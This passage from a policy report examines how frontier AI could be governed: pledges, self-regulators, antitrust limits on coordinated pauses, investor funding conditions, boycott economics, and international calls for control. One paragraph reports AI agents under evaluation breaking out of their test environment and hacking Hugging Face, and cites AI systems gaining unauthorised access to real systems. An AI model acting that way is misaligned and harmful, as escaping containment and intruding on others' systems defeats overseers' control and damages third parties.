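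American courts might also limit how much power Congress could give such a body. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision, because FINRA, a private body, was probably exercising government power without enough supervision. To halt a training run within days, a private AI regulator would therefore need a government agency able to review its order just as quickly.

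FINRA regulates more than 3,000 firms, none of them large enough to control it. A counterpart for frontier AI might have only six or seven members, each paying a large part of its budget. It would also regulate only American companies, and companies elsewhere would face the same rules only if their own countries' regulators adopted them. A treaty could require this, and the national bodies would then have roughly the same role for AI that national regulators have under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

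### If a company changes its mind

A developer that signed the White House Accord or the Paris Call could abandon it without breaking a contract or a treaty. It would face criticism and perhaps the president's anger, and ordinary law gives these promises a little additional force.

The FTC can take action against a company that deceives consumers, which may include advertising safeguards it does not have. But this power applies to false statements, so it would not cover a company's truthful announcement that it was dropping its auditor.

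Directors could also be liable. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Several signatories are Delaware corporations. Under the accord's fourth layer, their directors will receive written reports of safety problems, and ignoring them would risk liability. However, damages in such cases normally go to the company, and the standard of proof is high.

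Since January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company may still change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

| Pledge or proposal | What a developer must do to get out of it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Stop complying | Nobody directly |
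| Paris Call | Stop complying | Nobody directly |
| Its own safety policy | Publish a new version | California, if it breaks the current version |
| Employees' statement | Nothing, since it never bound the company | Staff who refuse to work |
| Self-regulator with voluntary membership | Resign | Nobody |
| Self-regulator with compulsory membership | Persuade lawmakers to change the law | The regulator and the agency above it |
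| US-led coalition | Depends on what its members put into law | Member governments |
| International body with inspectors | Persuade its government to leave the treaty | Its own government, then other parties |

Only the proposals that need legislation would bind a reluctant developer, and none has become law yet. Private contracts could also make a company's pledges binding, if investors insisted on them.

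### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result of regulation, because companies care a great deal about the rules for their own industry while voters hardly notice them. Established companies can then use safety rules to keep out new competitors.

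In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Two venture capitalists, Joe Lonsdale and Bill Gurley, have made similar accusations against the large AI companies. In a well-known 2023 talk on Stigler's theory, Gurley gave examples from telecommunications and medical software and warned that AI would be next.

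Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported an exemption in the California law for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. OpenAI's leaders had similarly said in 2023 that they wanted companies and open-source projects below a high threshold to be exempt from licences and audits.

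An exemption answers much of the charge. If an audit costs $10 million a year, it would take 20 percent of revenue from a start-up earning $50 million, a serious obstacle, but only 0.05 percent from a company earning $20 billion. With the exemption, the start-up pays nothing until it tries to compete at the frontier. If a training run there costs $500 million, the audit adds 2 percent to that cost.

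The cap in MIRI's draft spares existing models, so today's leaders would keep the best general-purpose models and face no new competitors. But they couldn't improve those models, and investors who had paid for growth would be unhappy, so a company is unlikely to seek such a rule for profit. A less strict cap, set just above the leaders' current models, could suit them well.

The critics have the weaker case when they treat self-interest as proof that the danger is invented. CFC makers stood to profit from selling the replacements, but the ozone layer still needed protecting. Stigler's theory of regulatory capture also applies to arrangements that Sacks likes. Under the White House Accord, six large companies write their own standards and hire their own auditors, and under a FINRA-style body they might elect some of the directors. A public agency with its own budget and staff would be less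 vulnerable to capture than either.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

The companies that signed the accord also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. If they used those meetings to agree to develop AI more slowly, they might be breaking the law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. When competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without asking whether it had good effects. Courts have not settled whether a joint pause in training counts as limiting output, but one could easily decide that it does, since a pause would delay customers' access to better models. Companies and executives can face criminal charges, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

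Good intentions are a poor defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an American engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a group of competitors may not decide for itself that competition is harmful. Approval from officials does not help much either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had propped up petrol prices with the knowledge of government officials, and the Court held that only the method of approval laid down by Congress could have protected them. Trump's signature on the accord would therefore probably not protect a joint slowdown. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not plan to sue, but customers and state governments still could.

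European law explicitly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. But the EU allows exceptions when consumers share in the benefits. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement among nearly all of Europe's washing machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models. AI companies would like to be compared with the washing machine makers, since they too would be giving up the more harmful product. They would have to show that the benefit was real, and the risk from a future model is much harder to measure than savings on electricity.

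China's anti-monopoly law likewise bans competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, with exceptions for some agreements in the public interest.

Much useful cooperation is still lawful. Each company may decide on its own to slow down. Companies may normally share information about security flaws, do safety research together and develop technical standards through an open process. They may also jointly lobby governments to restrict all of them, because American antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to government even when they are meant to reduce competition.

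Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023) proposed a scheme they call coordinated pausing. If a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses and tells the others, who also pause related work until they understand the problem. In the mildest of the four versions, only public pressure holds developers to the pause. In the second the companies sign an agreement, in the third they share one auditor who tests all their models, and in the fourth the law requires the pause. The agreement would do more than public pressure to hold a company that changed its mind, but it is also the version most exposed to an antitrust suit. A legal duty to pause avoids most of the antitrust risk, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired with one another.

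Congress could also permit an agreement without requiring one. After the oil crisis of 1973, the United States and other importing countries set up a programme to share oil in an emergency, which required rival oil companies to exchange information and coordinate supplies. A 1975 American law gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under the programme, if officials monitor their meetings and the companies keep full records. The Defense Production Act has a similar provision for voluntary agreements that the government approves for national defence, and companies used it to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lawmakers could write a similar defence for AI developers that pause together after a failed safety test. It would cover only the pause, so that the companies could not use the same meetings to fix prices.

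## Investors who would fund only developers that sign

Frontier developers need so much money that investors might be able to demand commitments that governments have not. Investors could set an investor condition, under which they fund only developers that sign specified commitments.

Nobody appears to have published a detailed version of this idea with wording that an investor could copy into a contract, and it is unclear who first proposed it. Investors would also need an agreement for developers to sign. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them" and wants the leading companies to start by agreeing on shared limits and a way to verify them. Investors could withhold funding from developers that ignored such limits, but only once the limits existed.

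The White House Accord and the Paris Call are poor candidates for such a condition, because a developer could sign either and change little. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed firmer limits, under which developers would agree not to exceed certain levels of capability until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One measure of capability he suggested was how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training.

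According to *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied that a developer could worsen a model's score on this measure without weakening the model. The measure also misses what a model gains from later training. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, but o3 was better at mathematics. These flaws would matter even more in a contract, because a company that could lose billions of dollars over a score would have a strong incentive to manipulate it. Compute is harder to disguise, but Kaplan said most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a condition set at that level would not have affected them.

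### Four ways to write the condition

In a private share purchase, investors could refuse to pay until the developer had signed. To make sure it kept its word, they could pay in instalments, or hold part of the money in escrow until an inspector confirmed how the developer had used its chips. They could also reserve the right to sell their shares back to the developer after a breach. Delaware law limits that right, because a company may not buy back shares if doing so would reduce the capital that protects its creditors.

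A lender has a stronger remedy if the loan agreement treats a breach as a default, because it can then demand immediate repayment. Other lenders may be able to do the same, since many loan agreements count a default on one large debt as a default on the rest. Some companies already have loans with a milder penalty for missing an environmental target. Their interest rate rises, but usually by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. On a $10 billion loan, an increase of 0.05 percentage points would cost $5 million a year, which a frontier developer would hardly notice.

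If a developer refused to sign, a pension fund or sovereign wealth fund could add that developer to its exclusion list, which names the companies the fund will not own. However, *Saving for the future or threatening the future*, by the human rights group BHRRC, which monitors companies, points out that many AI start-ups are privately held and so escape ordinary shareholder oversight. BHRRC also considers funds' current ethical screens too outdated to detect investments in military AI.

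A stock exchange could refuse to list a developer that had not signed. In the United States, the SEC would have to approve such a rule, and the courts might reject it. In December 2024 a federal appeals court struck down a Nasdaq rule that asked companies to disclose the diversity of their boards or explain why they lacked it. The court found the rule had too little to do with the purposes of the law that governs exchanges. A rule requiring developers to disclose dangerous incidents would be easier to defend than one requiring them to sign an international agreement, because investors need to know about events that could affect the share price.

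Investors who can enforce a condition in a private contract can also waive it. A shareholder who discovers a breach may prefer to say nothing, since enforcement could destroy the value of the investment. The developer could instead issue a special share to a foundation with no financial stake. The share's only power would be to block certain training runs. Investors could require this arrangement before investing, and they could not later waive the foundation's veto.

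### Who would certify compliance

Investors would need to know whether a developer had complied, and most could not inspect a data centre themselves. Without a treaty's inspectors, they would have to rely on a government testing institute, a private auditor or an industry body.

*Adapting financial regulation's institutional model* proposes an industry-funded regulator, similar to FINRA, that could take on this work. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a public agency. If developers needed the regulator's certificate to raise money, established developers on the board could delay a newcomer's certificate or go easy on one another. The independent directors or the public agency would therefore need to make certification decisions alone.

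Investors could also choose the auditor themselves and pay it from a common fund. This would stop developers from picking lenient auditors, as the Gujarat factories did. But shareholders also profit when a developer passes its audit. Lenders might be better at choosing the auditor. A loan pays the same interest however successful the model is, so they have less to gain from a risky one.

### The venture capital commitments of 2023

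In November 2023 more than 35 venture capital firms signed a set of responsible-AI commitments, the closest that investors have come to a shared condition for funding. Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit, organised the commitments with support from the US Commerce Department. The steps asked of start-ups included forecasting the risks of their products, testing the products for safety and being open about how they work.

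The investors promised to make reasonable efforts to encourage the companies they owned to adopt the commitments, and to consult the commitments when deciding whether to invest. They did not promise to withhold money, so an investor could find that a start-up met none of the commitments and still fund it. The commitments provided for no auditor and no penalty.

Some investors and founders criticized even these commitments online as a threat to start-ups and open-source software. Founders who disliked the terms could take money from firms that had not signed.

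No signatory is publicly known to have turned down a frontier developer because of the commitments. General Catalyst, whose chief executive helped found Responsible Innovation Labs, led a €600 million funding round for Mistral in 2024 and invested in Anthropic the following year. Neither investment necessarily broke the commitments, but both show how little the commitments restricted investors.

### Jaan Tallinn and Anthropic

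Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. In December 2026 he told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people failed to keep AI under control, Dina reports. He objects particularly to companies using AI to build more capable AI. He said "that process needs to stop", but that people could keep using current models during a moratorium.

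Tallinn asked governments to act and did not propose that investors withhold money. He said no government had realised what would happen in the next few years, and welcomed the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

Tallinn's own experience suggests why he might look to governments. He has said that Anthropic's founders would have raised the same amount without him, perhaps at a better valuation. If that is right, refusing to invest in 2021 would not have slowed the company, though he might have been able to attach conditions to the money. He could sell his shares now, but the buyer would probably worry less about extinction than he does.

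### Bans on investing in cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and some explode only later, when civilians find them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, in force since 2010, bans their use and production and forbids parties to assist anyone else in making them. Some governments take "assist" to include investment. In 2007, Belgium became the first country to restrict such investment by law. Ten others have followed, including the Netherlands, Switzerland, New Zealand and Italy.

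These laws have gaps. Belgium exempts funds that track a stock market index and allows finance for a manufacturer's unrelated projects. The Netherlands also exempts index investments if the manufacturers make up less than 5 percent of the index. Belgium's law required the government to publish a list of the companies concerned, but years later banks still had no official list and had to rely on campaigners and commercial data firms. Investors would face the same problem with an AI condition if no official body certified which developers met it.

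Singapore Technologies Engineering announced in 2015 that it no longer made cluster munitions, and Textron, the last American producer, gave them up in 2016. It is hard to tell how much investors influenced these decisions. Textron's orders were falling, and the American government had suspended shipments of cluster bombs to Saudi Arabia, a Textron customer, a few months earlier.

In 2020 the South Korean company Hanwha moved its cluster munitions business into a separate company, partly to win back foreign investors, and the new company kept making the weapons. A frontier developer could also avoid an investor condition by moving its riskiest training into a separate company, so the condition would have to cover affiliated companies and anyone who received the developer's models or staff.

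The United States, Russia and China never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and investors kept funding manufacturers. In 2018 the Dutch peace group PAX counted 88 financial institutions with almost $9 billion invested in seven manufacturers. Cluster munitions were also a small part of most manufacturers' business and so were easy to give up, whereas frontier models are nearly all of Anthropic's or OpenAI's business.

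Investors can also drop exclusions when politics change. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, worth about €2 trillion, has excluded makers of cluster munitions since 2005 and has long refused to invest in makers of nuclear weapons. In October 2026 a state commission proposed letting it buy shares in some nuclear weapons makers (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026). The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, called it a paradox that Norway relied on NATO's nuclear weapons while its fund could not invest in the companies behind them. Parliament has not yet decided on the proposal.

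The Norwegian government had already suspended the fund's ethics council. Under temporary rules, the fund cannot exclude any company on ethical grounds, according to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by ICAN Norway, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. The commission would also give Norway's central bank, which manages the fund, more responsibility for following up with companies, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026).

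The fund would not be entirely neutral in judging AI developers. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, appeared in Anthropic's marketing, calling Claude indispensable and crediting it with saving the fund's staff 213,000 hours of work. Nordseth (2026) reports in *Oljefondsjefen stilte opp for AI-reklame* that the fund later admitted it should have refused Anthropic's request. Many large investors are now customers of the companies they would have to threaten with a loss of funding.

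### What a boycott does to the cost of capital

When an investor sells shares in a company, someone else buys them, and the company neither gains nor loses money. But the sale can lower the company's share price. New shares then raise less money, so the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer investors, goes up. If it goes up enough, some projects are no longer worth doing.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, derive a formula for the size of this effect:

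increase in cost of capital ≈ *M* × *V* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*) × (1 − *ρ*²) × *s*²

*M* is the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, and *V* is the boycotted companies' share of the stock market's value. *γ* is the fraction of investors' money that joins the boycott, so *γ*/(1 − *γ*) shows how many shares each remaining investor must absorb. *ρ* is the correlation between the boycotted shares and the rest of the market. If the two move almost together, the boycotted shares are a good substitute for the others, and investors need little extra return to hold more of them. *s* is the volatility of the boycotted shares divided by that of the market.

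Berk and van Binsbergen applied the formula to American companies left out of a well-known ethical index. These companies made up 27 percent of the market, had a correlation of 0.93 with the rest and were about equally volatile, so *s* was 1. About 2 percent of fund money followed ethical rules. With *M* at 6 percent, the boycott raised the companies' cost of capital by 0.0044 of a percentage point. If a third of investors joined the boycott, the increase would still be only about a tenth of a point. They also found that joining the index raised a company's share price by about a quarter of one percent, too little to distinguish from chance. In a later summary, they wrote that over 80 percent of investors would have to take part in a boycott for it to have a significant effect.

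A frontier developer's shares are more volatile than those of that group of companies and less closely tied to the rest of the market. This makes a boycott stronger, because other shares are a poorer substitute. But the developer is also a much smaller part of the market, which weakens a boycott because other investors can absorb its shares more easily.

Suppose a developer is worth $1.75 trillion in a stock market worth $70 trillion, so *V* is 2.5 percent. Let its correlation with the rest of the market be 0.5 and its volatility three times the market's, and keep *M* at 6 percent. If a fifth of investors' money joins the boycott, the cost of capital rises by

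6% × 0.025 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 9 ≈ 0.25 percentage points

That is more than fifty times the original estimate. To see what it would cost the developer, suppose investors normally require a 12 percent return and expect profits to grow by 8 percent a year forever. In a standard valuation model, the share price is then proportional to 1/(12% − 8%), so a small rise in the required return lowers the price sharply. The last column applies this model to an offering that would otherwise have raised $81 billion.

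| Share of investors' money in the boycott | Rise in cost of capital (percentage points) | Reduction in money raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | $0.4 billion |
| 20% | 0.25 | $5 billion |
| 50% | 1.0 | $16 billion |
| 80% | 4.1 | $41 billion |

The figures depend heavily on the assumptions, and the formula is only approximate when most investors join the boycott. Still, a boycott by half of all investors would leave the developer with $65 billion. A company that expected a training run to earn 30 percent a year would not cancel it if its cost of capital rose from 12 percent to 13.

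The formula also shows a weakness in any voluntary boycott. The extra return that the developer has to offer goes to the investors who did not join. That return rises as more investors refuse to buy, which gives each of them a stronger incentive to break the boycott. In Barrett's trade model, by contrast, each country that joins gives the next a stronger reason to join.

### A boycott that moves money without changing its price

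Some economists don't accept the cost of capital as the right test. Favilukis, Garlappi and Uppal (2024) argue in *How Effective Are Portfolio Mandates?* that investment rules can move a lot of money even if the cost of capital hardly changes.

Their argument depends on how quickly returns fall as a business grows. If a company uses capital *K* to produce output *AKᵅ*, an extra dollar of capital earns

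*R* = *αAK*ᵅ⁻¹

When *α* is below 1, a company that loses capital earns more on each remaining dollar, which gives other investors a reason to replace the lost capital. When *α* equals 1, the return on each dollar is *A* however much capital the company has, so the loss gives other investors no reason to step in.

Favilukis and colleagues measure how much of a rule's intended effect remains after other investors respond. Suppose all investors start with half their money in green companies and half in polluting ones, and a rule makes half of them hold 75 percent in green companies. If the other investors didn't react, the overall green share would rise from 50 to 62.5 percent. If it rises only to 56.25 percent, half the effect remains. In their model of the American economy, at least half the effect remains, and the green companies' share of capital eventually rises by 4 percent.

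For a single developer, Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate is probably the better guide. Favilukis and colleagues accept that capital may be abundant compared with good ideas in the short run or in small parts of the economy, and other investors can then easily replace the missing money. Frontier AI as a whole is no longer small, and its data centres need so much money that replacement investors might be harder to find. However, the response that Favilukis and colleagues model takes years, and a developer could finish many training runs in that time.

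They also find that a mild rule covering many investors works better than a strict one covering few. A condition on investment might therefore do more good if it began with something most large funds could accept, such as outside inspections, rather than a halt to training.

### Developers with other sources of money

Google and Meta could ignore most investor conditions because they fund much of their AI work with money from their other businesses. In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, generated about $165 billion in cash from its operations, and Meta generated about $116 billion. A condition that slowed only Anthropic and OpenAI would mainly help Google and Meta.

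Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that concerned investors buy shares and use their votes to change a company, instead of selling. This would also be hard at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 percent of the votes, and at Google's parent company, Alphabet, where the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company has the power to choose most of the directors, which limits investors' influence whether they want the company to go faster or to stop.

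Such investors would have even less influence over Chinese developers. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early work. In 2024 the Chinese government set up a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the chip industry, and a year later it set up another of about 60 billion yuan for AI. Americans could not put conditions on most investments in the leading Chinese developers, because their government largely forbids those investments. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has banned American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

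The Treasury rule shows that a government can write a compute threshold into investment law. It applies to every American investor, so a careful fund does not lose out to a careless American rival. But its purpose is to slow China down, and it gives Chinese developers no way to regain American investment by accepting inspection. A requirement that investors fund only developers that sign would need to offer that route because, like trade limits on outsiders, it would work only if outsiders could join.

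### The duties of investors and directors

People who manage other people's money owe them a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in their interests. American law requires the managers of company pension plans to act solely for the plan's members. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had breached this duty by letting the environmental goals of its investment manager, BlackRock, influence its pension plan. The judge later awarded no damages because the members had not shown a loss, but the ruling will make the managers of other plans cautious.

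A pension fund could argue that it invests across the whole economy, so a catastrophe caused by one developer would hurt all its other investments. This is a reasonable argument for many funds together to refuse to fund developers that don't sign. It is weaker for one fund acting alone, which would give up a profitable investment without noticeably reducing the danger.

Investors who jointly refused to fund fast-moving AI developers could be sued. In a similar case, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in 2024, alleging that they had used their shareholdings to make coal companies cut production. In 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to proceed. An alliance of banks that had promised to cut the emissions they financed closed in October 2025, after most of the large American banks left.

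Large investors have also become less willing to press companies individually on such issues. Favilukis and colleagues cite a report that Vanguard supported none of the 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at American shareholder meetings in 2024, while BlackRock backed 4 percent. Any broad funding condition on AI developers would need both firms.

A developer's directors have duties too, and might say that shareholders could sue them for stopping work. *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that Anthropic could legally close itself because it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit. Delaware also makes these directors harder to sue, because shareholders can challenge the balance only if they together hold a minimum stake. OpenAI's main business has had the same legal form since 2025, but Google's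 and Meta's parent companies do not have it.

A reader of that essay suggested that a developer should secure the option to shut down before it sells shares to the public. That would have been a natural condition for investors to set, because new shareholders would have bought their shares knowing the company might shut down.

### Anthropic's $81 billion offering

Anthropic sold its first shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in the largest offering on record. According to the Associated Press, it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total, and the price rose 17 percent on the first day. That valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

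The offering gave investors a rare chance to impose a condition, because it had to raise a very large amount of money at once. *Anthropic Tells Investors Its AI Could Threaten Humanity* (WPS News, 2026) reports that the company had told prospective investors its systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Such a warning mainly protects the company, because shareholders cannot easily claim later that it hid the danger.

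Investors were not very interested in extinction risk. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings agency S&P, said "No" when Axios asked whether they cared about an AI apocalypse (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*). Some saw the danger as good for business, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was more concerned about operational or security failures that would cost shareholders money. Such investors would probably be more willing to support a funding condition that required outside security checks than one justified by extinction risk.

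Investors will find it much harder to impose conditions now that Anthropic's shares are public. The company already has the money, and anyone can buy its shares without agreeing to conditions. It will also join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on 21 December. Funds that track the index will then have to buy the shares, whatever their managers think of Anthropic's safety record.

Anthropic's shareholders can still propose votes at its annual meeting, and its directors will have to consider the share price when they need more capital. But investors who want to put a condition on future funding would have to attach it to a new share sale, a bond issue or a loan.

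### When a condition could still bite

*We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that stopping the AI race in 2023 would have cost tens of billions of dollars in venture capital, whereas by early 2026 seven big technology companies made up 34 percent of the S&P 500. A few dozen investors could have changed the terms of funding in 2023. More investors would have to cooperate now, but developers also need larger sums, which fewer investors can supply.

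A simple test shows why size matters. If a developer wants to raise *N* and investors would offer *S* in total at the price it wants, a boycott leaves it short when

*γ* > 1 − *N*/*S*

If investors had $400 billion available for an $81 billion offering, about 80 percent of that money would have to be withheld for the offering to fall short. If they had only $120 billion, a third would be enough. The developer could then lower its price, sell fewer shares or accept the investors' condition. If the condition were minor, such as allowing inspectors to count its chips, accepting it could easily be the best choice.

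Lenders may have the most influence over companies that seem too rich to need investors. Meta borrowed $30 billion in a single bond sale in October 2025 to help pay for its expansion, and spending on data centres has begun to exceed even the largest companies' cash. Banks tend to share large loans on common terms, so one well-drafted condition can cover many banks. Bonds are less promising, because thousands of buyers hold them and most accept only standard terms.

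Chip suppliers would be harder to replace than either. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which makes it both a supplier and a shareholder. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the White House meeting on the accord. Nvidia signed it and could refuse to sell chips to any developer that had not, a loss that no amount of advertising revenue would offset.

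Google, however, designs its own chips and supplies them to Anthropic, so developers could get around a condition imposed by Nvidia alone. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and Google. If TSMC also imposed the condition, a developer outside China that refused to sign would have almost no other source of advanced chips. But Nvidia and TSMC make their money by selling as many chips as possible, and a joint refusal to supply a customer could break antitrust law. They would be much more likely to impose the condition if their governments required it.

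## What governments outside the United States and China can do

Some of the governments that could impose such a requirement are outside the United States and China. Taiwanese law governs TSMC, and Dutch law governs ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Other governments control large markets, sites for data centres or public money. None of these governments can order an American or Chinese developer to stop a training run at home. In September 2026, twenty of them asked for more control over frontier AI.

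### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal on 21 September, as leaders gathered at the UN in New York. Støre had spent part of that month talking to foreign colleagues about warnings from inside the AI companies. He told reporters that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)).

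*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders. Two are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, so the accompanying release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, gives 22 countries, apparently by counting leaders. The list was open to others, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries a day later.

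The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc wrote.

The leaders want companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution".

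The leaders address their request for mandatory testing to companies, although only governments can make a test compulsory. Testing before release would also miss some of the danger. The leaders mention AI systems that had recently gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and the best-known case that summer began during a test, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A rule requiring companies to test models before selling them would not have prevented this unless it also covered the security of the tests themselves.

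Foreign evaluators' access to American models depends heavily on the US government. The Center for American Progress argues that the Trump administration's use of export controls on Anthropic's models in June created a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Because those controls covered every foreign person, a Finnish or Kenyan evaluator could have had a contract with Anthropic and still been denied access.

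### What the proposed institution could do

The leaders suggest that the institution could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They do not specify the thresholds or who would decide that a model had crossed one.

Such a body could write common tests, approve evaluators, collect incident reports and train inspectors for countries that have none. It could test any model on public sale. It could also try out the inspection methods that researchers have designed for data centres, if the host country consents. Poorer countries would gain most, because few of them can afford their own testing institute.

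An institution created by governments other than the United States and China could not enter a data centre in Texas or Hangzhou without permission, fine a company or stop a training run. The UN General Assembly can create a new body by majority vote, but it cannot give that body more power over states than the Assembly has. A separate treaty could, but only over the states that joined it. The institution might also learn of a dangerous model late, since a developer can use one internally for months before selling it.

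Governments can enforce an international institution's standards when the institution cannot, as they do in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well countries supervise their airlines, but it cannot ground a plane. The EU bans airlines that fall short of the international standards from its airspace. If the signatories of the September call did the same with AI, a developer would need to pass the institution's tests before it could sell in their countries.

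### What has followed

None of the later steps has opened negotiations on the institution. Five of the countries behind the call (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) also signed the Paris Call in November. Three days later, Norway and Britain agreed to share methods for testing advanced AI and to look for ways their international initiatives could support each other. The agreement, set out in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), creates no legal obligations. Norway was also working on a national AI safety strategy in October, according to Urke's *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (2026).

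Britain may take the next initiative. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

### The red lines deadline

A year before the Finnish and Norwegian call, during the UN meetings of September 2025, scientists and public figures published a firmer one. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. More than 200 people signed at first, including ten Nobel Prize winners, two former heads of state and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

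The campaign did not commit to particular red lines. Its examples, listed by CoinGeek, included letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and releasing AI hackers that could disrupt essential services. The campaign was more definite about the form of an agreement, which it said should have clear prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent oversight body. Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* objected that this left the hard part to governments.

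With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement, and they will almost certainly miss the deadline. In the call of September 2026, leaders asked only to explore the verification and the independent body, and the call contains no prohibitions. The Council of Europe's convention is written as a binding treaty, but it lets each party decide on bans and is not yet in force.

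Still, governments pay far more attention to AI than they used to. In the UN's general debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations raised AI, up from five four years earlier, according to the Assembly's president, cited in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN has two bodies that deal only with non-military AI, and neither can regulate anyone. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 with a single resolution, recorded in the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

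The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. It reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report that must be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies. Its role resembles that of the UN's climate panel. The UN General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Particle News' *UN General Assembly appoints 40-member scientific panel on AI*. The American government said the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. The panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese experts and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner who helped launch the red lines campaign (Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*).

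The panel can issue warnings. Aguirre notes that on the day of the Finnish and Norwegian call, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". But it has no right to inspect a company, so it knows only what developers and other researchers disclose.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others discuss the panel's work and compare policies. The co-chairs summarise the discussion, but the summary is not binding. The first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, drew thousands of participants and covered four broad themes, according to the opening session in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The next is due in New York in 2027.

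### The vote of 79 to 57

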